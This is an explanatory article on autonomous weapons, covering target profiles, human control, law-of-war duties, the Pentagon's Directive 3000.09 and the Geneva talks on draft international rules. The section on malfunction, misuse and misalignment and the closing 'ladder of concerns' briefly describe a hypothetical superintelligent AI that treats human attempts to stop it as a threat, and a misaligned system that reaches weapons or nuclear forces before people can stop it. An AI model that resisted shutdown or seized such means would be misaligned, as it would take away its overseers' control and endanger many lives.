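# Autonomous weapons and the "killer robots" debate: from machines that select targets to misaligned AI and nuclear escalation

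## What people mean by "killer robots"

"Killer robots" is the popular name for autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human decision once a person has switched them on. Diplomats in Geneva, where states have discussed such weapons since 2014, call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. News reports use both names, as Al-Monitor (2026) did in August when it covered a joint appeal by the United Nations and the Red Cross for international rules.

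The phrase has two other uses, and people who disagree about killer robots are sometimes talking about different machines. Some mean software that lists targets for soldiers to strike. Soon after reporters described Lavender, a program that the Israeli military reportedly used to rate people in Gaza as possible targets, the phrase appeared in the debate over such software, for instance in World Politics Review's *The Real ‘Killer Robots’ Are Already Here—and They’re Us*. Others mean a superhuman AI that turns on people. TNW's *A beginner’s guide to the AI apocalypse* (2019) uses the killer robots of the Terminator films as its example of a machine given the wrong objective by people. In those films, as Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* recounts, a defence computer called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

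Stop Killer Robots, the best-known campaign on the subject, is a coalition of more than 250 organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. It uses "killer robots" more strictly than most newspapers do. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the term covers only autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would normally be an autonomous weapon but not a killer robot in this sense. Lavender would not be a killer robot either. In *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza*, the coalition classed it as a data-processing system because a human separately decides on each strike and carries it out, but objected to it on much the same moral grounds as killer robots.

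### How a weapon selects a target

The user of an autonomous weapon releases it into an area for some period, and it fires when it encounters something that matches a description of a target. The user doesn't set the exact place or time of the strike. *Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, distinguishes applying force to a "what" in this way from applying it to a "where and when". A gun crew that shells a crossroads is an example of the latter, because it chooses a place and a time and the shell doesn't need a description of what it will hit.

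An autonomous weapon uses a sensor to measure something in its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radar echo. A computer, or a spring in crude weapons, compares the reading with a target profile, the set of conditions that stands for a target. If the reading fits the profile and any other conditions the designers built in also hold, the weapon applies force without a person checking the reading first.

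Landmines show most plainly how a weapon's target profile can match things its designers didn't intend to hit. An anti-personnel mine of the kind Article 36 describes goes off when anything presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms. It is designed for soldiers, but a child or a goat can also set it off. Fewer things can trigger an anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms, but a farmer's tractor can do so as easily as an army truck. This kind of mismatch is hard to avoid in any weapon that uses a target profile, because a profile narrow enough to exclude more bystanders may also miss real targets. Article 36 also describes a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who wants to use it to destroy armoured vehicles has to know that civilian cars match its profile too.

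So a weapon can "select" a target by matching a pattern, without deliberating. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, stresses this in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). It counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and notes that autonomous weapons may use artificial intelligence but need not. Some autonomous weapons are decades old. The Phalanx, a gun that finds and engages incoming threats on its own, entered service in 1980, according to Sari (2026), who studies the law of target selection.

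In machine learning, software builds its own model of a task from data. Sari expects this to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and surroundings. It can also produce a target profile that people cannot read. Neil Davison, an adviser at the Red Cross, explains in the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that people often find it extremely difficult to predict or explain how such a model reaches its output, and that some models keep changing while in use.

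The definition excludes a drone that navigates by itself but leaves the choice of target to a person, and a missile that locks on to a target someone has already picked. It also excludes software that only proposes targets, which is a decision-support system. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists these systems as a separate military use of AI and warns that they can be unreliable and unpredictable, and that people may rely too much on their output.

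### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate is about the human's role in this process. People often use that role to sort robotic weapons into three categories, which *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School, sets out. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon can attack only on a person's command; the standard example is a drone whose pilot approves each shot. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. Many missile-defence systems work like this because incoming missiles leave little time for approval. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon acts without any human input after activation, as a buried mine does for as long as it stays live.

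These labels describe a person's role but reveal little about how well the person performs it. An operator who has two seconds to cancel a strike is on the loop only in name. Human Rights Watch (2013) therefore used "fully autonomous" both for weapons with nobody on the loop and for weapons whose human supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. (The US military's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.) *Losing Humanity* quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but said that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

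A person in the loop, who must approve each attack, can also end up approving whatever the software proposes. Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. This concern brought target-listing software into the debate about autonomous weapons, although strictly speaking it falls outside that debate.

### Three duties in the law of war

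International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has no general rule written for autonomous weapons. It applies to them as it does to any other weapon, and three of its duties come up repeatedly.

- Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Soldiers who have surrendered, or whose wounds or sickness leave them defenceless, also have protection.
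- Proportionality: do not launch an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: take constant care to spare civilians. Among other things this means checking that the target is what it seems, choosing the means of attack that will do civilians least harm, and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

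All three bind people. According to the ICRC, a machine may carry out technical tasks, but the commanders and soldiers who plan, order or launch an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they are accountable for that judgement.

Autonomous weapons make the judgement harder mainly because the user has to make it when activating the weapon, before anyone knows what will set it off, where, or who will be nearby. A soldier with a rifle, by contrast, can judge the target in front of him. The ICRC concludes that the user of an autonomous weapon must be satisfied in advance about every strike it could make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. That is feasible for a system that watches an empty patch of sea for ten minutes, but it looks close to impossible for one that operates in a city for several days.

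Distinction depends heavily on the kind of target. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off, with one meant to hit ordinary utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, when fleeing families may be driving the same kind of truck. Proportionality raises a further problem, because the military value of destroying an object and the number of civilians around it both change during the fighting. As for precautions, a person can call off an attack only while they are still watching and have a working link to the weapon.

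### Malfunction, misuse and misalignment

A machine can go wrong in at least three ways, which call for different remedies. One is a malfunction, in which the machine fails to do what its designers built it to do. For example, the spring in an anti-vehicle mine might rust, causing the mine to go off under a person on foot. The obvious remedy is better engineering and testing.

In cases of misuse, the problem is the person using the weapon. The same mine, in perfect working order, kills villagers because someone buried it on the path to their well. *Losing Humanity* considers a larger case, in which a dictator turns armed robots on his own population and need not fear, as he would with troops, that they will refuse or change sides. More reliable robots would serve him better. Law, or control over who can get the weapons, might stop him.

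Misalignment, the least familiar of the three, occurs when an AI system pursues goals, or shows tendencies, that its developers and users did not intend. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gives an example. A passenger tells an obedient intelligent car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. The car has not malfunctioned and the passenger meant no harm, but the car followed the instruction literally, without accounting for what the passenger took for granted. The page lists lethal autonomous weapons as a separate example.

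Many mistaken strikes fit none of the three headings and are better described as ordinary error by the people who drew the target profile or chose where to use the weapon. A badly drawn profile looks a little like misalignment, because what people encoded differs from what they wanted. A heat-seeking weapon that burns a school bus has not malfunctioned, and its user may have meant no harm. But the weapon only reacts to engine heat, and a careful user can work out beforehand what else is hot. It has no goal that it could find new ways to achieve, whereas a capable system pursuing a goal may reach it in a way nobody considered. In the institute's more extreme example, a superintelligent system treats human attempts to stop it as a threat to overcome, which no mine or missile does.

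### The ladder of concerns

People use "killer robots" to refer to fears ranging from the death of one person to the end of civilisation. Six of these fears recur, and something different would have to go wrong for each to come true.

Wrongful or mistaken killing is at the lowest level. It happens when a weapon strikes a person or object that the law protects. This could occur because a sensor fails, an enemy feeds the weapon false signals, or its target profile is too broad for the area. A lawful target can also become protected as time passes. In the ICRC's example, a civilian vehicle that soldiers have requisitioned for a trip to the front is a lawful target only while they are using it. The ICRC also doubts that sensors could reliably distinguish a soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender from one who is about to shoulder it.

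Accountability is missing only when a wrongful strike occurs and the courts then fail to hold anyone responsible. Davison asks who will explain why an autonomous weapon hit a civilian bus. Human Rights Watch thought that holding the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable for an attack none of them chose would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that punishing the robot would achieve nothing.

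Cheap mass killing could happen with weapons that work as their makers intended, if someone who wants many people dead can afford very large numbers of them. Human soldiers limit massacres partly because a commander needs so many of them, and because some will refuse. The programme note for *AI in warfare*, a 2021 BBC lecture by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, mentions the belief that such weapons could kill on a scale not seen since Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

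Accidental escalation between states starts with an attack that no government wanted, or one that grows too fast for any government to follow. Two opposing systems might react to each other in ways that neither side tested, and the ICRC lists unforeseen interaction with enemy weapons among the dangers. The conflict escalates only if the other side believes the strike was deliberate and retaliates.

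A crisis between nuclear-armed states has to escalate further before it leads to nuclear use. Leaders might order a launch because of a false warning, or because they fear losing their weapons to a first strike. A computer with no authority over any missile might still contribute by supplying the warning, advising the leaders, or reducing the time in which someone could raise a doubt.

The top rung is misaligned AI. For this danger to be realized, a system must have a goal its makers did not intend, enough ability to pursue it against resistance, and access to some means of doing great harm, and the people in charge must notice too late or fail to stop it. That means could be autonomous weapons, nuclear forces or something else. The ladder ranks dangers by the size of the harm people fear, not by likelihood. Each danger can also arise without the others. A landmine can kill the wrong person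 without any AI, and a misaligned system could in principle do its damage without an autonomous weapon.

### From 2009 to the first UN talks

Organised opposition began among academics. In 2009 Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. The subject reached a wider public in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity* and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They said these weapons did not yet exist, but cited predictions that armed forces could have them within 20 to 30 years. On 21 November the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2013) described as the first such policy any country had announced.

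The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in April 2013, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts, and a month later Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, asked governments to adopt national moratoria. In November 2013 the 117 states then party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014. Talks under the treaty have continued since, but according to Overton's *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (2026), governments had still not agreed on binding rules as of 22 November 2026.

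## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. The directive is an internal rule, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, it doesn't bind the CIA or the police. But its definitions have spread into the wider debate, and the usual definition of an autonomous weapon is close to its wording. Michael Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that department directives come up for review every ten years. The Pentagon office where he worked at the time rewrote this one, and the department issued the new version as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

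### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies a weapon by what its operator still has to do after switching it on. The Congressional Research Service notes in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that technical sophistication hardly matters to this classification, so an autonomous weapon can be cruder than a semi-autonomous one.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, which is also what the term means in most of the debate. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, also called weapons with a human on the loop, which must be designed so that the operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

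A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may perform other functions by itself, such as tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and homing in. A missile that locks on only after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely the seeker will find only the chosen target when it turns on.

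The 2023 text defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a whole type, such as a model of tank. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if a crew sends it after six tanks they have just watched enter a wood, but autonomous if they send it to find any tank of that model. Paul Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, wrote in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, that this definition was the most significant clarification in the new version.

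The same hardware can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how it is used. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to engage, which makes the Altius semi-autonomous in practice. For review, the directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous only if nobody intends it to work autonomously in any of its modes, and commanders may not later use it that way without new approval.

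### From proposal to battlefield

Every weapon under the directive must be tested, including semi-autonomous ones. Testers check the hardware and software, try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. If the weapon uses AI, the tests must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. Lawyers also review every weapon. Once troops have a weapon, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its software or surroundings that call for more tests.

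Some weapons also need approval from senior officials. The directive exempts four kinds:

| Weapon | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised, fires only at objects, defends a base or crewed vehicle against a sudden or massed attack | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised, fires only at objects, defends drones or uncrewed vessels | Not needed |
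| Autonomous, uses only non-lethal and non-kinetic force, and only against objects | Not needed |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including any that selects people as targets | Needed twice |

The Phalanx gun on navy ships belongs in the second row. Its operator can switch it to an automatic mode when missiles arrive too fast for a person to respond, and it needs no extra review because it is purely defensive.

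A weapon in the last row needs its first approval before formal development, which starts once the technology is mature. Horowitz stresses that earlier research and prototyping are unregulated. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, all have to agree. They check whether the design leaves room for human judgement and keeps the weapon within its limits of time and place. They also check whether how it chooses targets takes account of the danger to everyone and everything else. A testing plan and a preliminary legal review are enough at this stage.

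The second approval comes before the weapon goes into operational use, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief among the officials who give it. They need test results that assess how the weapon performs in realistic conditions and show that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and the full legal review must be complete. If the makers later change the algorithms, the intended targets or the setting so much that the old approval no longer covers the weapon, it goes through both reviews again.

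The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since passed a law, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason for it and how long it should last.

It is not publicly known whether any weapon has gone through the senior review. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said none had needed to, according to DefenseScoop (2023), and at a January 2023 briefing an official would not comment on individual weapons. Congress now requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but these go to its defence committees.

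### What falls outside

The directive does not apply to mines, which the Red Cross counts as crude autonomous weapons. It also excludes unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, and any system that is not a weapon system.

That last exclusion has become the most important one. It is usually read as covering decision-support software, so the tests and approvals above do not apply to a program that only proposes targets, although other rules may. The boundary is a little odd, because the Department of Defense lists pointing out possible targets and ranking selected ones among the autonomous functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may have. If engineers move those functions from the weapon to a computer at headquarters, the directive no longer seems to cover them.

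### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. American diplomats use the same phrase at the UN, where many other states prefer "meaningful human control".

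According to Horowitz, the only human role the directive requires is for an informed person to decide on the use of force before the weapon acts. He calls the common belief that a person must approve each shot a myth. The words "human in the loop" appear nowhere in the directive, and he writes that the omission was intentional.

Horowitz gives the example of a future missile in an air battle where communications have failed. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator launches the missile. It then turns on its seeker, finds a target with image recognition and flies at it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz thinks both people have exercised judgement, much as they do with today's radar-guided missiles. He considers an autonomous tank a harder case because it would encounter so many different situations and targets that it would probably need a lot of human oversight and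 a narrower mission.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official gave the opposite account. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text supports Horowitz, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further input from an operator and sets out how to get such a weapon approved. The official may have meant only that somebody always orders the mission. Horowitz complains that senior leaders switch between the two senses of "loop", and he would drop the word altogether. Someone reading the official's statement would probably expect a human check on every strike, which the directive doesn't guarantee.

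### The argument over the 2023 version

Human Rights Watch, again working with the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, reviewed the new version within three weeks. Its main objection was that the directive bans nothing. Even a weapon that selects people as targets needs only senior approval, which the deputy secretary can waive. Outsiders cannot tell what counts as an appropriate level of judgement, or who decides. Human Rights Watch also found the wording weaker than in 2012. Testing was then meant to "ensure" that weapons work as they should, but in 2023 it was meant to provide "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears six times. The drafters had also removed the word "control" in several places. The clinic concluded that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop.

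Scharre agreed about "sufficient confidence", which he called "a softer requirement", and he found looser rules elsewhere in the directive. The old exemption for supervised defensive weapons applied only where people were on site and could shut the weapon down manually. The new one also covers weapons that operators supervise remotely over a network to defend a base, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Any one of the senior officials can now, it seems, request a waiver, whereas the old wording implied they had to ask together.

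But Scharre also found stricter rules. The limit on the area of an attack was new, and he reads it as barring the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. Human Rights Watch also welcomed this change. The duty to send modified weapons back for review and the check on risks to people and things that are not targets were new too.

Two of Human Rights Watch's objections look weaker beside the full text. The new definition of "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable collateral damage, but Human Rights Watch left that part out of its quotation and feared that the definition would cover only attacks on the wrong target and not other civilian harm. It also objected that the drafters had cut a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties, but other paragraphs still require designers and testers to guard against interference by such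 parties. An official explained at the briefing that "control" had raised questions about how it differs from "judgment".

The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the policy as unchanged. Horowitz's defence is that the senior review only sets requirements that any weapon should meet. A weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail the legal review, so a separate ban would add little. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Lauren Kahn (2023) argued that the real problem with the 2012 version was that it was unclear. Human Rights Watch had wrongly called it a moratorium, and some Pentagon leaders treated it as a barrier to building anything autonomous.

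The directive's defenders and Human Rights Watch mostly agree on what it does. The defenders see it as quality control, while Human Rights Watch wants a limit on autonomy. Testing can show whether a weapon hits its intended targets, but not whether a machine should be selecting people at all. Human Rights Watch also asked for openness about the reviews, and there it has the better case. If a rigorous process is the safeguard, as the defenders argue, people outside the Pentagon need some evidence that it takes place.

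### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year.

Searches in early December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no new version. The department may have finished one without publishing it. By law the secretary must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. The January 2023 text remains the latest public version, and the changes in the rewrite are not publicly known.

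The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. Its first aim is faster adoption of AI, but it also requires that AI systems be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Horowitz's missile seems to fall short of this requirement, because nobody can correct it after launch. The Pentagon might reply that fixing the software before the next launch counts as corrective action.

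In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz wrote that an update was already expected and made sense given the pace of the technology, but that its merits depended on its substance. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried, and warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter on 12 June that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. His office listed six questions, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allies would withdraw the use of their bases.

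Senators have also tried to put parts of the policy into law, as reported in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defence bill would make some of the testing rules law. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft does not specify what that judgement would involve, so the law would be as ambiguous as the policy on this point.

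### Where the weapon ends

The order to rewrite the directive set off a debate that summer about its definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Pentagon officials are wrong to think of an "autonomous weapon system" only as a drone or a missile. The paper estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions in Ukraine, and one small attack drone can take three to six people to operate. Only software can run such a force at scale. Both sides are building programs that combine sensor feeds and track thousands of drones, and the paper predicts that these programs will eventually choose targets and how to strike them. A program that did so would select and engage targets in the directive's sense, even though it is software running on a server.

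CSIS therefore proposes to count as an autonomous weapon any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands munitions. The directive's tests and approvals would then cover the whole chain from sensor to strike. The paper argues that the United States should commit to autonomy and build this software soon, so the proposal is not meant to slow development.

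The proposed definition would still cover only systems that act without human intervention, although the paper suggests that the directive would apply to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. A program that recommends a target and waits for an officer's approval would still not be an autonomous weapon, however quickly the officer approves. To cover advisory software, the Pentagon would have to treat it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon or drop the exclusion for systems that are not weapons.

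Just Security argues for a more modest update. In one of its examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The original order was semi-autonomous because a person had selected a specific group. If the drones now hunt for single tanks across the area, it is unclear whether that selection still applies, or whether the commander is responsible if the drones hit an unlawful target. A time limit on each selection would solve part of the problem, but the right limit would depend on how fast the target can move.

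The article's other example is "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for systems that plan and carry out multi-step operations alongside human staff. These systems do not clearly fit any of the directive's categories. The article suggests, much as CSIS does, that autonomy may in future lie less in individual weapons than in the network connecting them.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rewrite was overdue, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed up the use of drones and robots in all the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service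 is to set up its own component. The new command is separate from a similarly named body that US Southern Command launched in the spring, which MeriTalk described as a unit for work against drug cartels and in disasters.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, but a planning team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. Vincent (2026) obtained the team's schedule of 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach a first operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act in time.

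The command's name covers more than the directive's category. Its approved mission is to build cheap "unmanned capabilities" quickly and in large numbers, and a drone with a remote pilot is unmanned but not an autonomous weapon. If the command fields weapons that choose their own targets, the 2023 directive would apply to it as it does to the rest of the department. The directive would probably conflict with Hegseth's wish for soldiers and engineers to adapt their machines in rapid cycles, because it requires an approved weapon to go through two senior reviews again after any substantial change to its algorithms or targets. The pending rewrite of the directive could relax that rule, and until then the deputy secretary can waive it case by case.

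## The Geneva talks and the draft international rules

The Pentagon's directive binds only the US Defense Department. Binding rules for all armed forces would need a treaty, which states have mainly tried to prepare in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and its members could add a sixth on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

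In 2017, three years after the talks began, the parties moved them from informal meetings to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2023 they asked the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let states that oppose a treaty help draft something that might become one. The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. The Group adopted the revised text by consensus on 4 September 2026.

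### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The adopted text describes these systems as one or more weapons combined with technological components, "operating together", that must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by the operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Sari finds that this wording leaves important questions open.

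The three verbs describe successive steps. A drone identifies a target when it recognises an object as a tank, selects it when it chooses to attack that tank, and engages it when it attacks. In November 2024 the draft covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage". By December 2025 the draft had dropped the "and/or", and a weapon had to do all three by itself. Sari points out in his working paper on target selection that fewer weapons qualify on that reading. A weapon that chooses among tanks an operator has recognised on a screen would have counted in 2024 but might not now.

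Another dispute was over how much a person can decide in advance before a weapon stops being autonomous. Under the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, so a drone told to look for tanks is autonomous. The June 2026 draft added an exception for cases in which the people behind the attack have determined "the specific target or group of targets". The exception resembles the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category but omits the Pentagon's specification that a type of tank is not a "group".

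The word "lethal" was also a problem. The December text made clear that a weapon could qualify even if people sometimes used it only to damage objects or cause injury. The adopted text moves loss of life into the main description. Because that description depends on what a system can do, a weapon that could kill presumably still counts when someone uses it only to burn an empty truck, but a gun that can only shoot down drones might not.

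The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under the old phrase, the station was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. Under the new phrase, it is harder to tell what counts as part of the weapon, especially in a network where one sensor spots a vehicle, a computer elsewhere classifies it and the nearest drone attacks. In den Bosch told delegates that the two phrases mean the same thing. Sari doubts this and thinks states might now have to carry out a legal review of equipment that is not a weapon, only because it could feed information to one.

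### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

In den Bosch presented the adopted elements to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides the description of the weapons, he listed the application of humanitarian law and related prohibitions, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. The December text shows what these parts contained nine months earlier.

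The draft's prohibitions were firm but mostly restated existing law. States could not use autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or for some other reason can't be used lawfully. They also could not direct the weapons at civilians, or use them if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires. That last rule comes closest to banning unpredictable weapons, but it depends on the circumstances, so the same weapon might be legal at sea and illegal in a town.

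The restrictions were more specific and went further than most existing rules, but the text only said that states "should" follow them. They included:

- limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a guarantee that the weapon can't significantly change the parameters of its mission without a person, for example by learning during use;
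- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

No paragraph of the text prohibited weapons that target people. The restriction to military objects would rule out attacks on people, including soldiers, if read literally, but it was only a recommendation, and its stated purpose was to protect civilians.

All these restrictions were meant to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the "meaningful human control" that the Red Cross and the campaigners want. The text required a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, including those concerning the effects of the weapon's choice of target, but it did not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could probably meet the text's requirement before launch if the weapon was predictable enough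 and operated in a small enough area for a short enough time.

The remaining parts covered what states should do before and after an attack. They should test weapons in realistic conditions, train operators, and act against biased data and automation bias. They also had to have effective ways to investigate possible violations of the law. People and states would remain responsible because, in the draft's words, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

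### The last week of drafting

By the morning of 3 September 2026, the day before the session ended, in den Bosch had circulated a revised draft and gone through the changes, according to another automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, leaving the matter to future negotiations. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" in it because it sounded like a treaty, but the chair thought that "should" would weaken duties states already have.

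Other changes were smaller. States now had to ensure only that people *can* understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, rather than that they do. The chair also shortened a paragraph near the end to avoid interfering in countries' internal matters. Delegates met informally that evening to discuss the paragraphs on the human role.

The Swiss delegation called the draft a minimum and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. It would judge the text on three points, including whether it kept the "two-tier approach" of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. South Korea, Canada and France were ready to accept the text as it stood. Austria regretted the deleted paragraph but kept negotiating.

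The 4 September text was apparently weaker still. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that language on human control and protection had disappeared. Some reference to control survived, since in den Bosch still described the result as requiring "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered the text a retreat from what the Group had achieved but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

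### Rival lines

Since 2021, the Red Cross has recommended prohibiting two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. Under its proposal, states could use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, only where there are no civilians, and only with a person supervising who can step in. The Geneva draft does not include the prohibition on targeting people. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the Red Cross's law blog on 3 December, urged states to take up that prohibition again.

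In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons and for meaningful human control over the rest. It warns that the talks have concentrated so much on compliance with existing law that the broader purpose of human control could get lost. The campaign believes a weapon should not decide whether a person dies, even if it satisfies every rule on distinction and proportionality.

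The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. It defines autonomous weapons broadly, but that does little to restrict it when the rules are non-binding. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It called human control important but wants each state to choose the form of control.

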